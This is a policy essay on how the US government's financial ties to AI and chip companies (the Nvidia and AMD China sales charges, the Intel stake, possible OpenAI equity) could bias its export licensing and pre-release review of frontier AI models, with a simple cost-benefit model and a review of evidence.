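# When governments earn money from the AI companies they regulate

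## How a government's income from a company can affect the way it regulates it

Governments earn money from the companies they regulate by taxing profits, collecting duties on tobacco and royalties on oil, and, in many countries, owning the railway or the power company. The officials who collect the money usually work in separate agencies from those who write the safety rules, and neither group has much reason to think about the other.

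In artificial intelligence, the US government increasingly both earns money from companies and regulates them. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* estimates that it has announced about 30 deals to take shares in private companies. It owns about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, making it the largest shareholder, and has arranged to take a percentage of what Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, earns on certain sales to China. The government also decides which chips can be exported, and since June 2026 it has had a say in when the most capable AI models are released to the public. Its financial interests might lead it to approve a sale or release that it would otherwise have refused, or they might not affect its decisions at all.

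### Conflict of interest and bias

A decision-maker has a conflict of interest when a financial or other interest could favour a different decision from the one their duty requires, whether or not it affects what they decide. Regulatory bias occurs when a regulator decides differently than it would have without the financial interest. Anyone can find a conflict of interest by reading a contract or a share register, but bias is much harder to find because that requires knowing what the regulator would otherwise have decided.

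The OECD (2003), an organisation of mostly rich countries, draws the same distinction in its guidelines for public servants. Under its definition, officials have a conflict of interest when their private interests "could improperly influence" how they do their job. If an interest has actually compromised a decision, the OECD prefers to call it misconduct, abuse of office or corruption. It also has separate categories for apparent conflicts, which look improper to outsiders but are not, and potential conflicts, which would arise if the official took on certain duties later.

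These guidelines deal with private interests, such as a minister's own shares. A shareholding that belongs to the treasury can also create a conflict, because an official who must judge whether a product is safe, or whether a sale endangers national security, has no mandate to raise money through that decision. One could argue that no conflict exists, since the shareholding makes no official richer and public revenue is itself a public interest. The usual remedies also fit badly. The OECD expects officials to give up the interest or abstain from the decision, as a minister who owns shares can do, but a government cannot abstain from decisions about its own budget.

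### Four ties and what each one rewards

A *revenue share* is a fixed percentage of a company's sales that the company pays to the government. The government earns more when the company sells more, even if the sales bring the company no profit, and it loses none of that money if the product later does damage. The incentive is strongest when the company owes the share only on sales that need an export licence, which is government permission to sell a restricted product abroad. The government then earns money only if it grants the licence. Nvidia's payments on its China sales work this way. None of the other ties links the government's income so directly to a single licensing decision.

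An *equity stake* is ownership of part of a company through its shares. A government that holds one gains from whatever raises the share price, including good products and growth but also public contracts, light regulation and a competitor's setbacks. Scandals and accidents lower the price, so leniency is not always in the government's financial interest. A state can hold shares directly or through a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that it owns. If the state owns or controls the whole company, the company is a state-owned enterprise.

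A *golden share* is a small or symbolic share that carries special rights, such as a veto over the sale of the company. It gives the government control but almost no income. It still creates a conflict of interest, because officials share responsibility for any company decision they approved or could have vetoed. An investigation of that decision is therefore partly an investigation of those officials.

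*Tax dependence* is a government's reliance on a few companies or one industry for a large part of its tax revenue. It gives the government a reason to want those companies to book profits in the country and, above all, to stay there. The size of the revenue relative to the budget matters more than the sum. A billion dollars is negligible for the US Treasury but significant for a small country, where ministers may consider the risk of a company leaving even if it has not threatened to.

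### A decision rule

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to delay a product. Let H be the harm the delay would prevent, in dollars and weighted by its probability. Let C be the delay's total cost to everyone, including waiting customers, the company's owners and the treasury. A neutral regulator orders the delay when H is greater than C.

Now let F be the income that the government itself would lose, and let w be the extra weight that the regulator gives to this loss. The regulator then orders the delay only when

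H > C + wF.

If w is zero, the income does not affect the decision. If w is positive, the income changes the outcome only in close cases, where H is greater than C but no greater than C + wF. The government still refuses a plainly dangerous product, and it would have approved a harmless one anyway.

The second rule is mistaken because it counts part of the loss twice. Suppose a delay costs a company $3 billion of profit, on which it would have paid $0.63 billion in tax. The shareholders lose $2.37 billion and the treasury loses $0.63 billion, for a total of $3 billion. A regulator who counts $3 billion for the company and then adds $0.63 billion for the treasury has counted the tax twice. A tax, stake or revenue share divides the loss between the shareholders and the government without increasing it.

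The one good argument for a small positive w is that a government that loses income has to borrow or raise other taxes, and taxes discourage some useful work and investment. Economists call this extra burden the marginal cost of public funds. If replacing a lost dollar costs the economy an additional 20 cents, that justifies w = 0.2, but not counting a dollar of government income as worth two dollars of anyone else's.

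Take a six-month hold on a new product that costs a firm $10 billion in sales and $20 billion in market value. The government's own loss depends on how it is tied to the firm:

| Tie | Calculation | Government's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 25% revenue share | 25% of $10 billion in sales | $2.5 billion |
| 5% equity stake | 5% of $20 billion in market value | $1 billion |
| 21% profit tax, 30% profit margin | 21% of $3 billion in profit | $0.63 billion |

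Suppose also that the hold costs society $12 billion in total and would prevent an expected $13.5 billion of harm. A neutral regulator would order it. If w is 1, the regulator counts each dollar of the government's loss a second time. The expected harm avoided must then exceed $12.63 billion for a regulator with the tax claim to order the hold, $13 billion for one with the equity stake, and $14.5 billion for one with the revenue share. The first two would still order the hold, but the regulator with the revenue share would not.

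The revenue share is so large in this example because it applies to sales rather than profits. At a 30% margin, the firm makes $3 billion on its $10 billion of sales. After paying the government $2.5 billion, it keeps $500 million before tax. The government therefore stands to gain five times as much from the approval as the company does.

### Does a profit tax already do the same?

The best objection to this concern is that governments have taxed company profits for a century. The US federal tax on corporate profits is 21%, which financially resembles a 21% stake in every profitable company, with no say in how it is run. If that has not ruined regulation, the objection goes, another 5% in one firm should not either.

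The table understates the objection because its tax figure covers only the six months of the hold. When a firm's market value falls by $20 billion, investors expect lower after-tax profits for years to come. If those profits would have been taxed at the full 21%, the treasury loses about $5.3 billion in tax over those years (20 × 21/79), more than five times its loss on the stake. By this measure, the 5% stake adds less than a fifth to the government's existing financial interest. The objection seems to me largely right about the amounts, at least for a company that pays the full rate. A company that still runs at a loss pays no profit tax, though its shares may already be worth a great deal.

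A profit tax gives a government reason to want a profitable industry, while a stake in one firm gives it reason to want that firm to win. The tax falls on all companies alike, so if customers who cannot get a delayed product buy from competitors, the government collects tax from the competitors instead. If competitors with the same margin pick up $8 billion of the lost $10 billion in sales, the six-month tax loss shrinks from $630 million to $126 million, but the loss on the 5% stake stays at $1 billion. The American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* warns that a government that became a shareholder would protect incumbents. Equal stakes in every large developer, which OpenAI reportedly has in mind for its own offer of shares, would remove the favouritism between firms, but the government would still have an interest in not slowing the industry as a whole.

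The value of a government's shares is also more visible than the effect of its decisions on tax receipts. US law keeps company tax returns confidential, and an official who delays a product will normally never learn how the delay affected tax receipts. A listed share has a public price throughout the trading day, and it can drop within an hour of an announcement. Politicians notice these prices. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) put the rise in Intel's shares since the government bought in at nearly 400%, and President Trump, pointing to that deal, said he "should be a stockbroker", according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*. The second article also calculates that 2% of a company worth $3 trillion would come to $60 billion. A figure like that is easier to use in a speech than a marginal change in corporate tax receipts.

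Taxes also differ from equity stakes and revenue shares in who controls the money. Congress sets the tax rate, the tax service collects the money, and it goes into the general budget. Executive branch officials negotiate equity deals and revenue shares themselves. The Intel purchase needed no new appropriation, because the administration used money left over from the CHIPS Act, a subsidy law that the Commerce Department administers. Commerce also issues export licences, so an official there can be responsible for both the success of an investment and a licensing decision that affects its price. This seems to me the most serious difference between a tax and a stake, and it is also the easiest to remove, by having somebody else manage the shares.

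### Reasons an owner might be stricter

Owning part of a company may also help a government regulate it. Regulators often know less about a product than the company does, but a part-owner may be able to ask for internal test results, put a director on the board, or tell the managers to wait. A government with these rights might catch a danger that an outside inspector would miss, and stop it without a hearing or a lawsuit. This applies only to stakes that come with votes or access. A passive 5% stake gives the government a financial interest in the company but little extra knowledge of it.

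The state also pays when things go wrong. It compensates victims, rescues banks, repairs networks and loses tax income in the slump that follows. Let G be the part of the avoided harm that would have fallen on the government's own budget. If the regulator gives its budget extra weight on both sides, it orders the delay when

H + wG > C + wF.

A government will be stricter than a neutral regulator if it stands to lose more from a disaster (G) than from a delay (F), and more lenient if F is larger. For frontier AI, where the feared accidents are very large, G could well be larger, but I doubt it influences decisions as much as its size would suggest. F is a known sum in this year's accounts, while G is a guess about a loss that may come after the current officials have left office. Owning shares does little to correct this, since a shareholder can lose no more than the value of the shares,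 however great the damage to everyone else.

Officials may also be stricter in public with the state's own company because they expect to be accused of favouring it. None of these arguments settles whether a government's income from a company makes regulation stricter or more lenient, and the effect may differ from one industry to another.

### Leniency without any public money

Regulators can also be lenient toward an industry that pays the government nothing beyond ordinary taxes. Regulatory capture occurs when lobbying, shared staff or reliance on an industry's information bends regulation toward that industry's interests. The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of the theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries as a rule obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They can do so because each firm has much more at stake than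 each customer. A rule that costs a hundred million customers a dollar each and brings three firms $33 million each will have three determined supporters and hardly any opponents. Inspectors may also hope for jobs in the industry, and the agency may depend on the companies to explain what the product does.

Companies could easily gain influence over their regulator in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, counts it as an advantage that only a small number of firms build these systems, because the law can keep track of them. But having so few firms also makes it easier for them to organise, and they hold most of the technical knowledge.

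Regulatory capture requires effort from the industry, while a government's financial interest can affect its decisions even if the company never lobbies. Each can strengthen the other. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* warns that AI companies could use public ownership to "purchase political indulgence", and calls for institutional firewalls between the state's roles as shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority. Because capture and financial interest can both lead to lenient decisions, leniency toward a company that pays the government is weak evidence that the payment was the reason.

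### The decisions that could bend

In the United States, the Commerce Department grants export licences for chips and now also for AI models. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, used its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate out foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Two weeks later, a second letter exempted some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented, and an Anthropic customer has sued to overturn it. In the European Union, national authorities issue export licences under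 a common EU regulation.

**Pre-release review** is government examination of an AI model before the developer makes it widely available. The US version is based on Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of access before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The NSA runs the scheme with the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA, which has lost a third of its staff under the present administration, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. The Treasury, which is in charge of federal revenue, therefore has a role in a safety review, though it is more likely to be there to protect banks than to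 protect income.

The review is formally voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. A security executive quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* calls voluntary review "the legal ceiling" on what a president can do without Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this leaves a gap if a major developer declines to take part. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* disputes that any developer is free to decline after what happened to Anthropic. In late June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the government cleared it for a broad launch in early July.

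The administration completed the detailed framework in August. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*. Without published criteria, outsiders have little basis for judging what a neutral decision would have been.

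The EU does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Under its AI Act, they must notify the European Commission of models powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate such models and restrict their sale.

**Incident investigation.** In October 2026 President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Fortune, 2026). The task force has told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The technical testers work at CAISSI, a Commerce Department centre with a budget of $10 million a year. The centre has no permanent head, has stopped publishing its test reports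 and now reports informally to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). In the EU, developers of the most powerful models report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

**Fines.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursues unfair and deceptive business practices, the Commerce Department punishes export violations, and state attorneys general enforce state laws. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that the FTC's chairman is also one of the force's four leaders, and that the force answers directly to the president and his chief of staff. One of its tasks is to keep America in the lead. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

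**Rule-writing.** Congress could set binding federal rules on testing before release but has instead relied on executive orders and a voluntary accord with six developers. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may allow industry leaders to found a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. In the EU, the Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the national governments adopt them. Corporate income tax in the EU goes to the national treasuries, not to the Commission, so an interest in a company's profits can affect the rules mainly through the national governments that vote on them.

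### What would show bias

Bias, as defined above, is the gap between the decision a regulator made and the one it would have made if the state had no stake in the company. The closest available substitute for that second decision is how the same regulator treated similar companies in which the state had no stake, during the same period. For example, an agency might delay four in ten risky products from every company before the state buys a stake in one of them. If the agency then delays only one in ten of that company's risky products, though they are no safer than before, and still delays four in ten from the others, it is natural to suspect that the purchase caused the change.

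The earlier record matters because governments buy shares in companies that they want to rescue or consider strategic, and they would probably have treated those companies gently anyway. Comparing sales within a single company can be even better evidence. If only some of its sales carry a payment to the government, and the regulator is easier only on those, lobbying is a poor explanation because the same lobbyists work for all the sales. If the decision rule is correct, leniency should also grow with the sum at stake and appear in the close cases.

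There are few frontier AI companies to compare. The Center for American Progress names only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as American developers with a clear lead. In June 2026, the US government had announced no stake in Anthropic or OpenAI, but it still treated them differently, giving Anthropic a binding order and OpenAI a request. Someone had reported a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, and the company had been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February. Either could explain the difference. GPT-5.6 then received clearance within days of press reports that OpenAI might offer the government 5% of its shares. The timing is weak evidence of a link, because OpenAI had said in June that it expected a broader release within weeks.

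## The US share of Nvidia's and AMD's chip sales to China

In August 2025, the US government asked Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD for 15% of their revenue from selling certain AI chips to China. Four months later, it set a rate of 25% for a much more powerful chip. It has collected far less than the first forecasts implied, mainly because China's government discouraged or blocked most purchases.

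### From a halt to a 25% charge

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In response, Nvidia designed the H20 and AMD designed the MI308, weaker chips that fell outside the limits. The H20 calculates more slowly than Nvidia's best chips, but it moves data to and from memory quickly, which makes it useful for running trained AI models.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip with similar memory speed. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. AMD, which faced the same requirement for its MI308, warned that it could lose up to $800 million. Three months later the administration reversed the policy and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

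The Commerce Department had still not issued the licences when Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, met President Trump on 6 August. It began issuing them within days. On 11 August Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% in return for his approval and that Huang had bargained him down to 15%. He also called the H20 obsolete.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the sales. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, and until then officials would by default have refused to license such a chip for China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that issues export licences, began judging each application separately. It capped shipments to China at half the volume the seller supplies to American customers and required an independent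 laboratory in the United States to test the chips.

The testing requirement also triggers the payment. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips would otherwise have no reason to pass through the United States on their way to China. Entering the country for testing subjects them to a 25% import tariff that Trump imposed on a narrow group of advanced chips that same month. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes collecting the tariff as the purpose of the route. The testing may also help security by confirming that a shipment contains what the licence allows, but a laboratory in Taiwan could presumably have done it.

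### Why the payment became a tariff

The US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Southern delegates, whose states depended on exports of tobacco and rice, insisted on the clause in 1787, and the Supreme Court has read it strictly. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp.* (1998), the justices unanimously struck down a harbour charge of 0.125% on the value of exported cargo. They held that the government may charge exporters for a service, but the charge must roughly match each exporter's use of the service, which the value of the cargo does not measure. A 15% share of chip sales has the same defect, because examining a licence for a billion dollars of chips does not cost the government $150 million.

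A second obstacle is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which forbids the government to charge a fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. Peter Harrell, who handled international economic policy in the Biden White House, raised the constitutional ban as soon as the 15% arrangement became public. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said at the time that the Commerce Department was still working out the arrangement's legal basis and mechanics.

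The government could defend the payment as a voluntary contract, though a company that cannot sell without the licence is hardly free to decline. It could also argue that a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to China is never "exported from any State". That argument is stronger, but it addresses only the constitutional objection, not the ban on licence fees.

Nvidia did not treat the arrangement as binding. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in late August 2025 that "the USG has not published a regulation codifying such requirement" (Fortune, 2025). Tim Teter, the company's top lawyer, later told members of Congress that he had informed the administration Nvidia would not pay, because he saw no legal basis for the charge, according to News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026).

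A tariff avoids most of these difficulties. The constitutional ban applies only to exports, and Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows the president to tax imports on national security grounds. Customs officers collect the money at the border and pass it to the Treasury, so the government needs neither a contract nor the company's consent.

The tariff is still open to challenge. It exempts chips destined for American data centres and several other domestic uses, so much of its burden falls on chips that will be re-exported. Customs law normally refunds nearly all the duty on imported goods that a company later exports, and the tariff can raise money only if that refund does not apply. A court might therefore decide that the tariff is an export tax collected when the chips enter the country. Sending the chips through an American laboratory also weakens the government's position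 in one respect, because they are now exported from a US state.

Somebody would have to sue to challenge the tariff, and Nvidia is the obvious plaintiff. It reported in August 2026 that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers, so it could easily show a loss. But a company that sued would be suing the government that decides whether to grant its next licence.

### What the companies sold and the government earned

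Kress estimated in August 2025 that Nvidia could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in a single quarter if political obstacles cleared. At 15%, the government would have received $300 million to $750 million. By late October, sales under the licences had reached about $50 million, according to a summary of Nvidia's accounts by Game Industry Library (2025). The government's share would have been about $7.5 million. If Nvidia acted on Teter's position, it paid the government nothing.

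The Chinese government was the main obstacle. After members of the US Congress proposed compulsory tracking features for exported chips, it publicly questioned whether the H20 contained hidden vulnerabilities and discouraged companies from buying it. AMD did better for a while, reporting about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, had said that AMD was prepared to pay the 15%, which would have been about $58.5 million on those sales.

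Sales of the H200 began just as slowly. BIS issued the first licences in February 2026, but Nvidia said later that month that it had earned no revenue from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August China began admitting some H200s under its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each buyer's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips and that most had to stay outside the mainland.

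In August, Nvidia told investors to assume no revenue from AI chips in China for the quarter ending 25 October, even though the first H200s had already shipped (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). But it sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products there that quarter. In November, Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced that the shipments had stopped. She did not give a reason or say whether they would resume (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*).

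There appears to be no official figure for the government's receipts, so the estimates below apply the relevant rate to the companies' reported sales.

| Chip and period | Sales to China | Rate | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20, August to October 2025 | about $50 million | 15% | $7.5 million, if paid |
| MI308, October to December 2025 | about $390 million | 15% | $58.5 million, if paid |
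| H200, late April to July 2026 | under $890 million | 25% | under $223 million |
| H200, August to October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 25% | about $600 million |

The third row is an upper limit, because Nvidia disclosed only that these shipments made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data centre revenue. Together, the rows suggest the government received between $600 million and $900 million, most of it from one quarter. AMD's 2026 sales would add a little more. The company forecast about $100 million for the first quarter, which would yield $25 million at the higher rate.

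The actual total could be lower, because customs charges the tariff on a chip's declared import value, which may be less than the final price. It could also be higher. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, and the tariff would have been $4.5 billion if all of them had passed through American customs. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the same price, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, which fits much better with the same report's statement that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

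Even the highest of these figures is small compared with federal revenue of more than $5 trillion a year, and with what Nvidia already owes in tax. Nvidia recorded $11.8 billion of income tax expense in the quarter to July 2026, some of it due to other governments. The estimated $600 million from the best quarter of H200 sales is about a twentieth of that.

### Did the money change the decision?

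The order of events counts against the idea that money caused the first reversal. The administration promised the H20 licences in mid-July 2025, but the 15% share became public only in August. In between, officials linked the reversal to trade with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the H20 controls as a "negotiating chip" in the trade talks, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected their removal to a deal on rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need and which come mostly from China.

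The trade talks fit the timing of the government's decisions well. It restricted the H20 in April, when the US and China were raising tariffs on each other almost daily, and relented in July, after the two countries had reached a truce. Nvidia's lobbying explains the reversal less well, because Huang had also lobbied before the April decision, without success. The argument that China should depend on American chips also explains it less well, because Nvidia had made that argument for years and the administration adopted it publicly only after deciding to allow the sales.

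Money may have mattered more in the second step, when the government issued the licences it had promised. Trump said he made the payment a condition of his approval. If that is literally true, he would have refused the licences without it, and the payment was decisive. But he may equally have been charging for licences he had already decided to grant without payment. Teter's testimony somewhat favours the second reading, because Nvidia received licences from August 2025 onwards even though no rule required payment and its lawyer had rejected the demand. However, the reported testimony does not include the date of the refusal, so officials may have issued the first licences expecting to be paid.

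The H200 decision is harder to explain by the truce alone. Trump met Xi Jinping, China's president, on 30 October 2025, more than five weeks before the approval. Huang visited Trump again on 3 December, only five days before the announcement, which is weak evidence that lobbying influenced the decision. The January rule followed both the summit and, as AsiaOne notes, months of lobbying by Huang, so the order of events cannot separate their effects.

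By then, a government that wanted revenue also had a reason to offer a better chip. The H20 had earned it almost nothing, and Chinese buyers were unlikely to pay for a chip their own government disparaged, so only a more powerful one could bring in significant revenue. But Nvidia had the same reason to ask for the H200, and either motive would lead to the same decision.

Some of the pressure on BIS staff came from its head, Kessler, who pushed them to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people who spoke to The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. This suggests that the ordinary licensing process might have produced slower or fewer approvals. The accounts don't show whether Kessler cared about the tariff or was carrying out a policy the president had announced. His department has other financial dealings with chipmakers, including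 the Intel shareholding, but the accounts give no sign that these dealings affected the licences.

Two later decisions limit how far revenue can explain the administration's policy. Trump left Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips out of the December arrangement, although a 25% share of Blackwell sales would probably have earned much more than the same share of H200 sales. On 16 November 2026 the government barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers over the internet. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that this rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion of data centre revenue in the following year, Technopolis News reports. At Nvidia's current margins and tax rate, that would reduce its income tax by roughly $5 billion to $7 billion, many times what the H200 has earned the government. The tax loss would be small if other customers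 took the chips, as Kress expects.

The November rule fits one pattern that would point to bias, because the government tightened its policy on sales that brought it no special payment, while the H200, which did bring one, remained eligible for licences. But the overseas data centres can hold Blackwell chips, which are considerably better than the H200, so a regulator with no financial stake might well have made the same distinction.

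This evidence establishes a conflict of interest but does not prove that it biased the decisions. The truce is the best explanation for the July reversal. Lobbying may have done more than revenue to win approval for the H200, but the timing alone cannot settle that. The payment may have made both decisions easier for Trump to defend, because he could present a concession to China as a deal that earned money for Americans. That would be a political influence, and it would not depend much on how much money the government received. Bessent's reaction in August 2025 supports this interpretation, because he called the 15% arrangement a model that the government could extend to other industries before it had brought in any significant revenue.

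### The case for the sales and the case against

Defenders of the arrangement argue that China will get AI chips anyway, and that if Nvidia stays away, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers will win the customers, the profits and the programmers who write software for their products. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology, but hold back the best ones. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the market would be "a disservice to our country". On this view, the sales already serve the national interest, and the 25% is a bonus for taxpayers. Fortune (2025) reported that Kress made a similar point about the H20, saying that "every licensed sale we make will benefit the U.S. economy".

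Chris McGuire, a former national security official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, rejects the first step. He estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce only about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year, and that this percentage would fall in the years after. If Chinese companies cannot get enough chips from anyone, they will use imported H200s in addition to Huawei chips, not in place of them, and China's total computing power will grow.

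China's conduct in 2026 partly supports both sides. Chinese companies wanted more H200s than their government would let in, which supports McGuire's view that they are short of computing power. But the government turned most of the chips away, which Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, attributes to a wish to build demand for China's own chip industry. Officials in Beijing therefore seem to share the belief of the sales' American defenders that imports would hold back Chinese chipmakers. They also appear determined not to become dependent on American chips, and a plan to make China dependent on them cannot work if its government refuses them.

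John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, warned in August 2025 against setting a precedent that rewards the government for granting licences to sell China technology that improves its AI. His objection holds even if selling the H20 was harmless, because the government will have the same incentive when it decides whether to license the next, more powerful chip. The H200 came up for decision four months later. That timing fits his concern but does not prove him right, because there are other explanations.

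Another criticism is that the payment does not reduce the danger. A chip that would help China's military helps it just as much after Nvidia has paid 25%, and there is little reason to require a licence for a chip that would not. The tariff also discourages very few sales, because Nvidia has absorbed the whole cost and Chinese buyers pay the same price as before. The number of chips that reach them depends on the two governments' permits. This weakens the case an economist might make for charging for a risky product, which is that the charge discourages the least valuable sales and compensates the public for the rest.

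### Attempts to limit the president's discretion

The bans on export taxes and licence fees have been only a partial safeguard. They probably kept the government from collecting the 15%, but they did not stop it from issuing the licences, and within months it had found a seemingly lawful way to charge more.

Several members of Congress have tried to restrict the licences instead. In October 2025 the Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defence bill. It would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American customers before exporting them to China, but negotiators dropped it from the final law. Days before Trump announced the H200 decision, senators from both parties introduced the SAFE CHIPS Act, which would require the Commerce Department to deny licences for chips above the existing limits, including the H200, for 30 months.

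The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a period to review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with major arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026 by a large bipartisan majority. None of the three bills prohibits the government from taking a payment on a sale it allows, so under the AI OVERWATCH Act an administration could still negotiate a percentage of the revenue and then ask Congress not to object.

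## The US government's shareholding in Intel

In August 2025 the Commerce Department converted $8.9 billion of grants into a 9.9% stake in Intel. The government now gains or loses from anything that moves Intel's share price, whereas its income from Nvidia's chips depends on individual sales.

### How the grants became shares

Intel was the world's largest chip manufacturer for more than two decades, but TSMC had overtaken it by 2017, and in 2024 Intel lost $16.6 billion in a single quarter. That autumn the Commerce Department promised Intel up to $7.8 billion under the CHIPS Act for factories in four states, and up to $3 billion more for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for military and intelligence use. Commerce would pay for the factories in instalments as Intel reached milestones, and could stop paying if Intel missed a completion date, according to *Verified Stockholder Derivative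 Complaint* (Paisner, 2026), an Intel shareholder's lawsuit against the later deal.

In March 2025 the Trump administration paused the remaining payments to renegotiate them, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). On 7 August Trump publicly demanded that Intel's new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. Tan went to the White House four days later, and Trump has since said that he asked Tan for 10% of the company during that visit.

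About a week after that meeting, David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, offered to release the money in return for roughly a tenth of Intel's shares. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) draws on WIRED's reporting of internal Intel papers from the lawsuit. According to Intel's notes, Shapiro warned its finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusing would have consequences he could not predict. The directors recorded that they found the terms unattractive, but they approved the deal on 22 August.

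Trump then wrote that the United States had paid nothing for the shares, which he valued at about $11 billion. That understates what Intel received. By the end of June 2025, Intel had collected $2.2 billion for its factories and earned another $850 million that Commerce had not yet paid. Most of the remaining $5.7 billion depended on future milestones. The government agreed to pay that money early and to drop most of the conditions. But Intel could have received the same money without giving up any shares if it had finished the work and Commerce had kept to the original contract.

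### The terms

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the notice it filed with the US securities regulator, divides the deal into three parts:

| Part | Shares | Price to the government | When the government gets the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory grants | 274.6 million | $5.7 billion ($20.74 each) | As Intel receives the money |
| Secure Enclave | 158.7 million | $3.2 billion ($20.00 each) | From escrow, as Intel receives the money |
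| Warrants | up to 240.5 million | $20.00 each, if it uses them | Only if Intel's ownership of its factory business falls below 51% within five years |

The first two parts come to 433.3 million shares at an average of $20.47. The warrants are rights to buy more shares at a fixed price, and their condition presumably exists to discourage Intel from selling its factories. Yet such a sale would let the government earn about $9 billion by using all the warrants, at the late November 2026 share price of $57.40.

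The escrow terms create another odd incentive. If Intel has not received all the Secure Enclave money when the programme ends, for whatever reason, the government gets half of the corresponding shares without paying, and the other half lapse. For every 100 shares, the government can pay $2,000 and receive all 100, or pay nothing and receive 50. It makes more by paying only if the share price is above $40. The price was about $25 when the two sides signed, so the government then stood to make more by withholding the money, though it would have risked losing the secure chips.

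The government has no seat on Intel's board. It received ordinary voting shares and promised to vote them as the board recommends, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said three days before the agreement that the shares would be non-voting (Fortune, 2025). The government may vote as it likes on any proposal that would break the agreement, make it harder for Intel to comply, or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government. The last exception is broad because the government itself can judge the state of the relationship.

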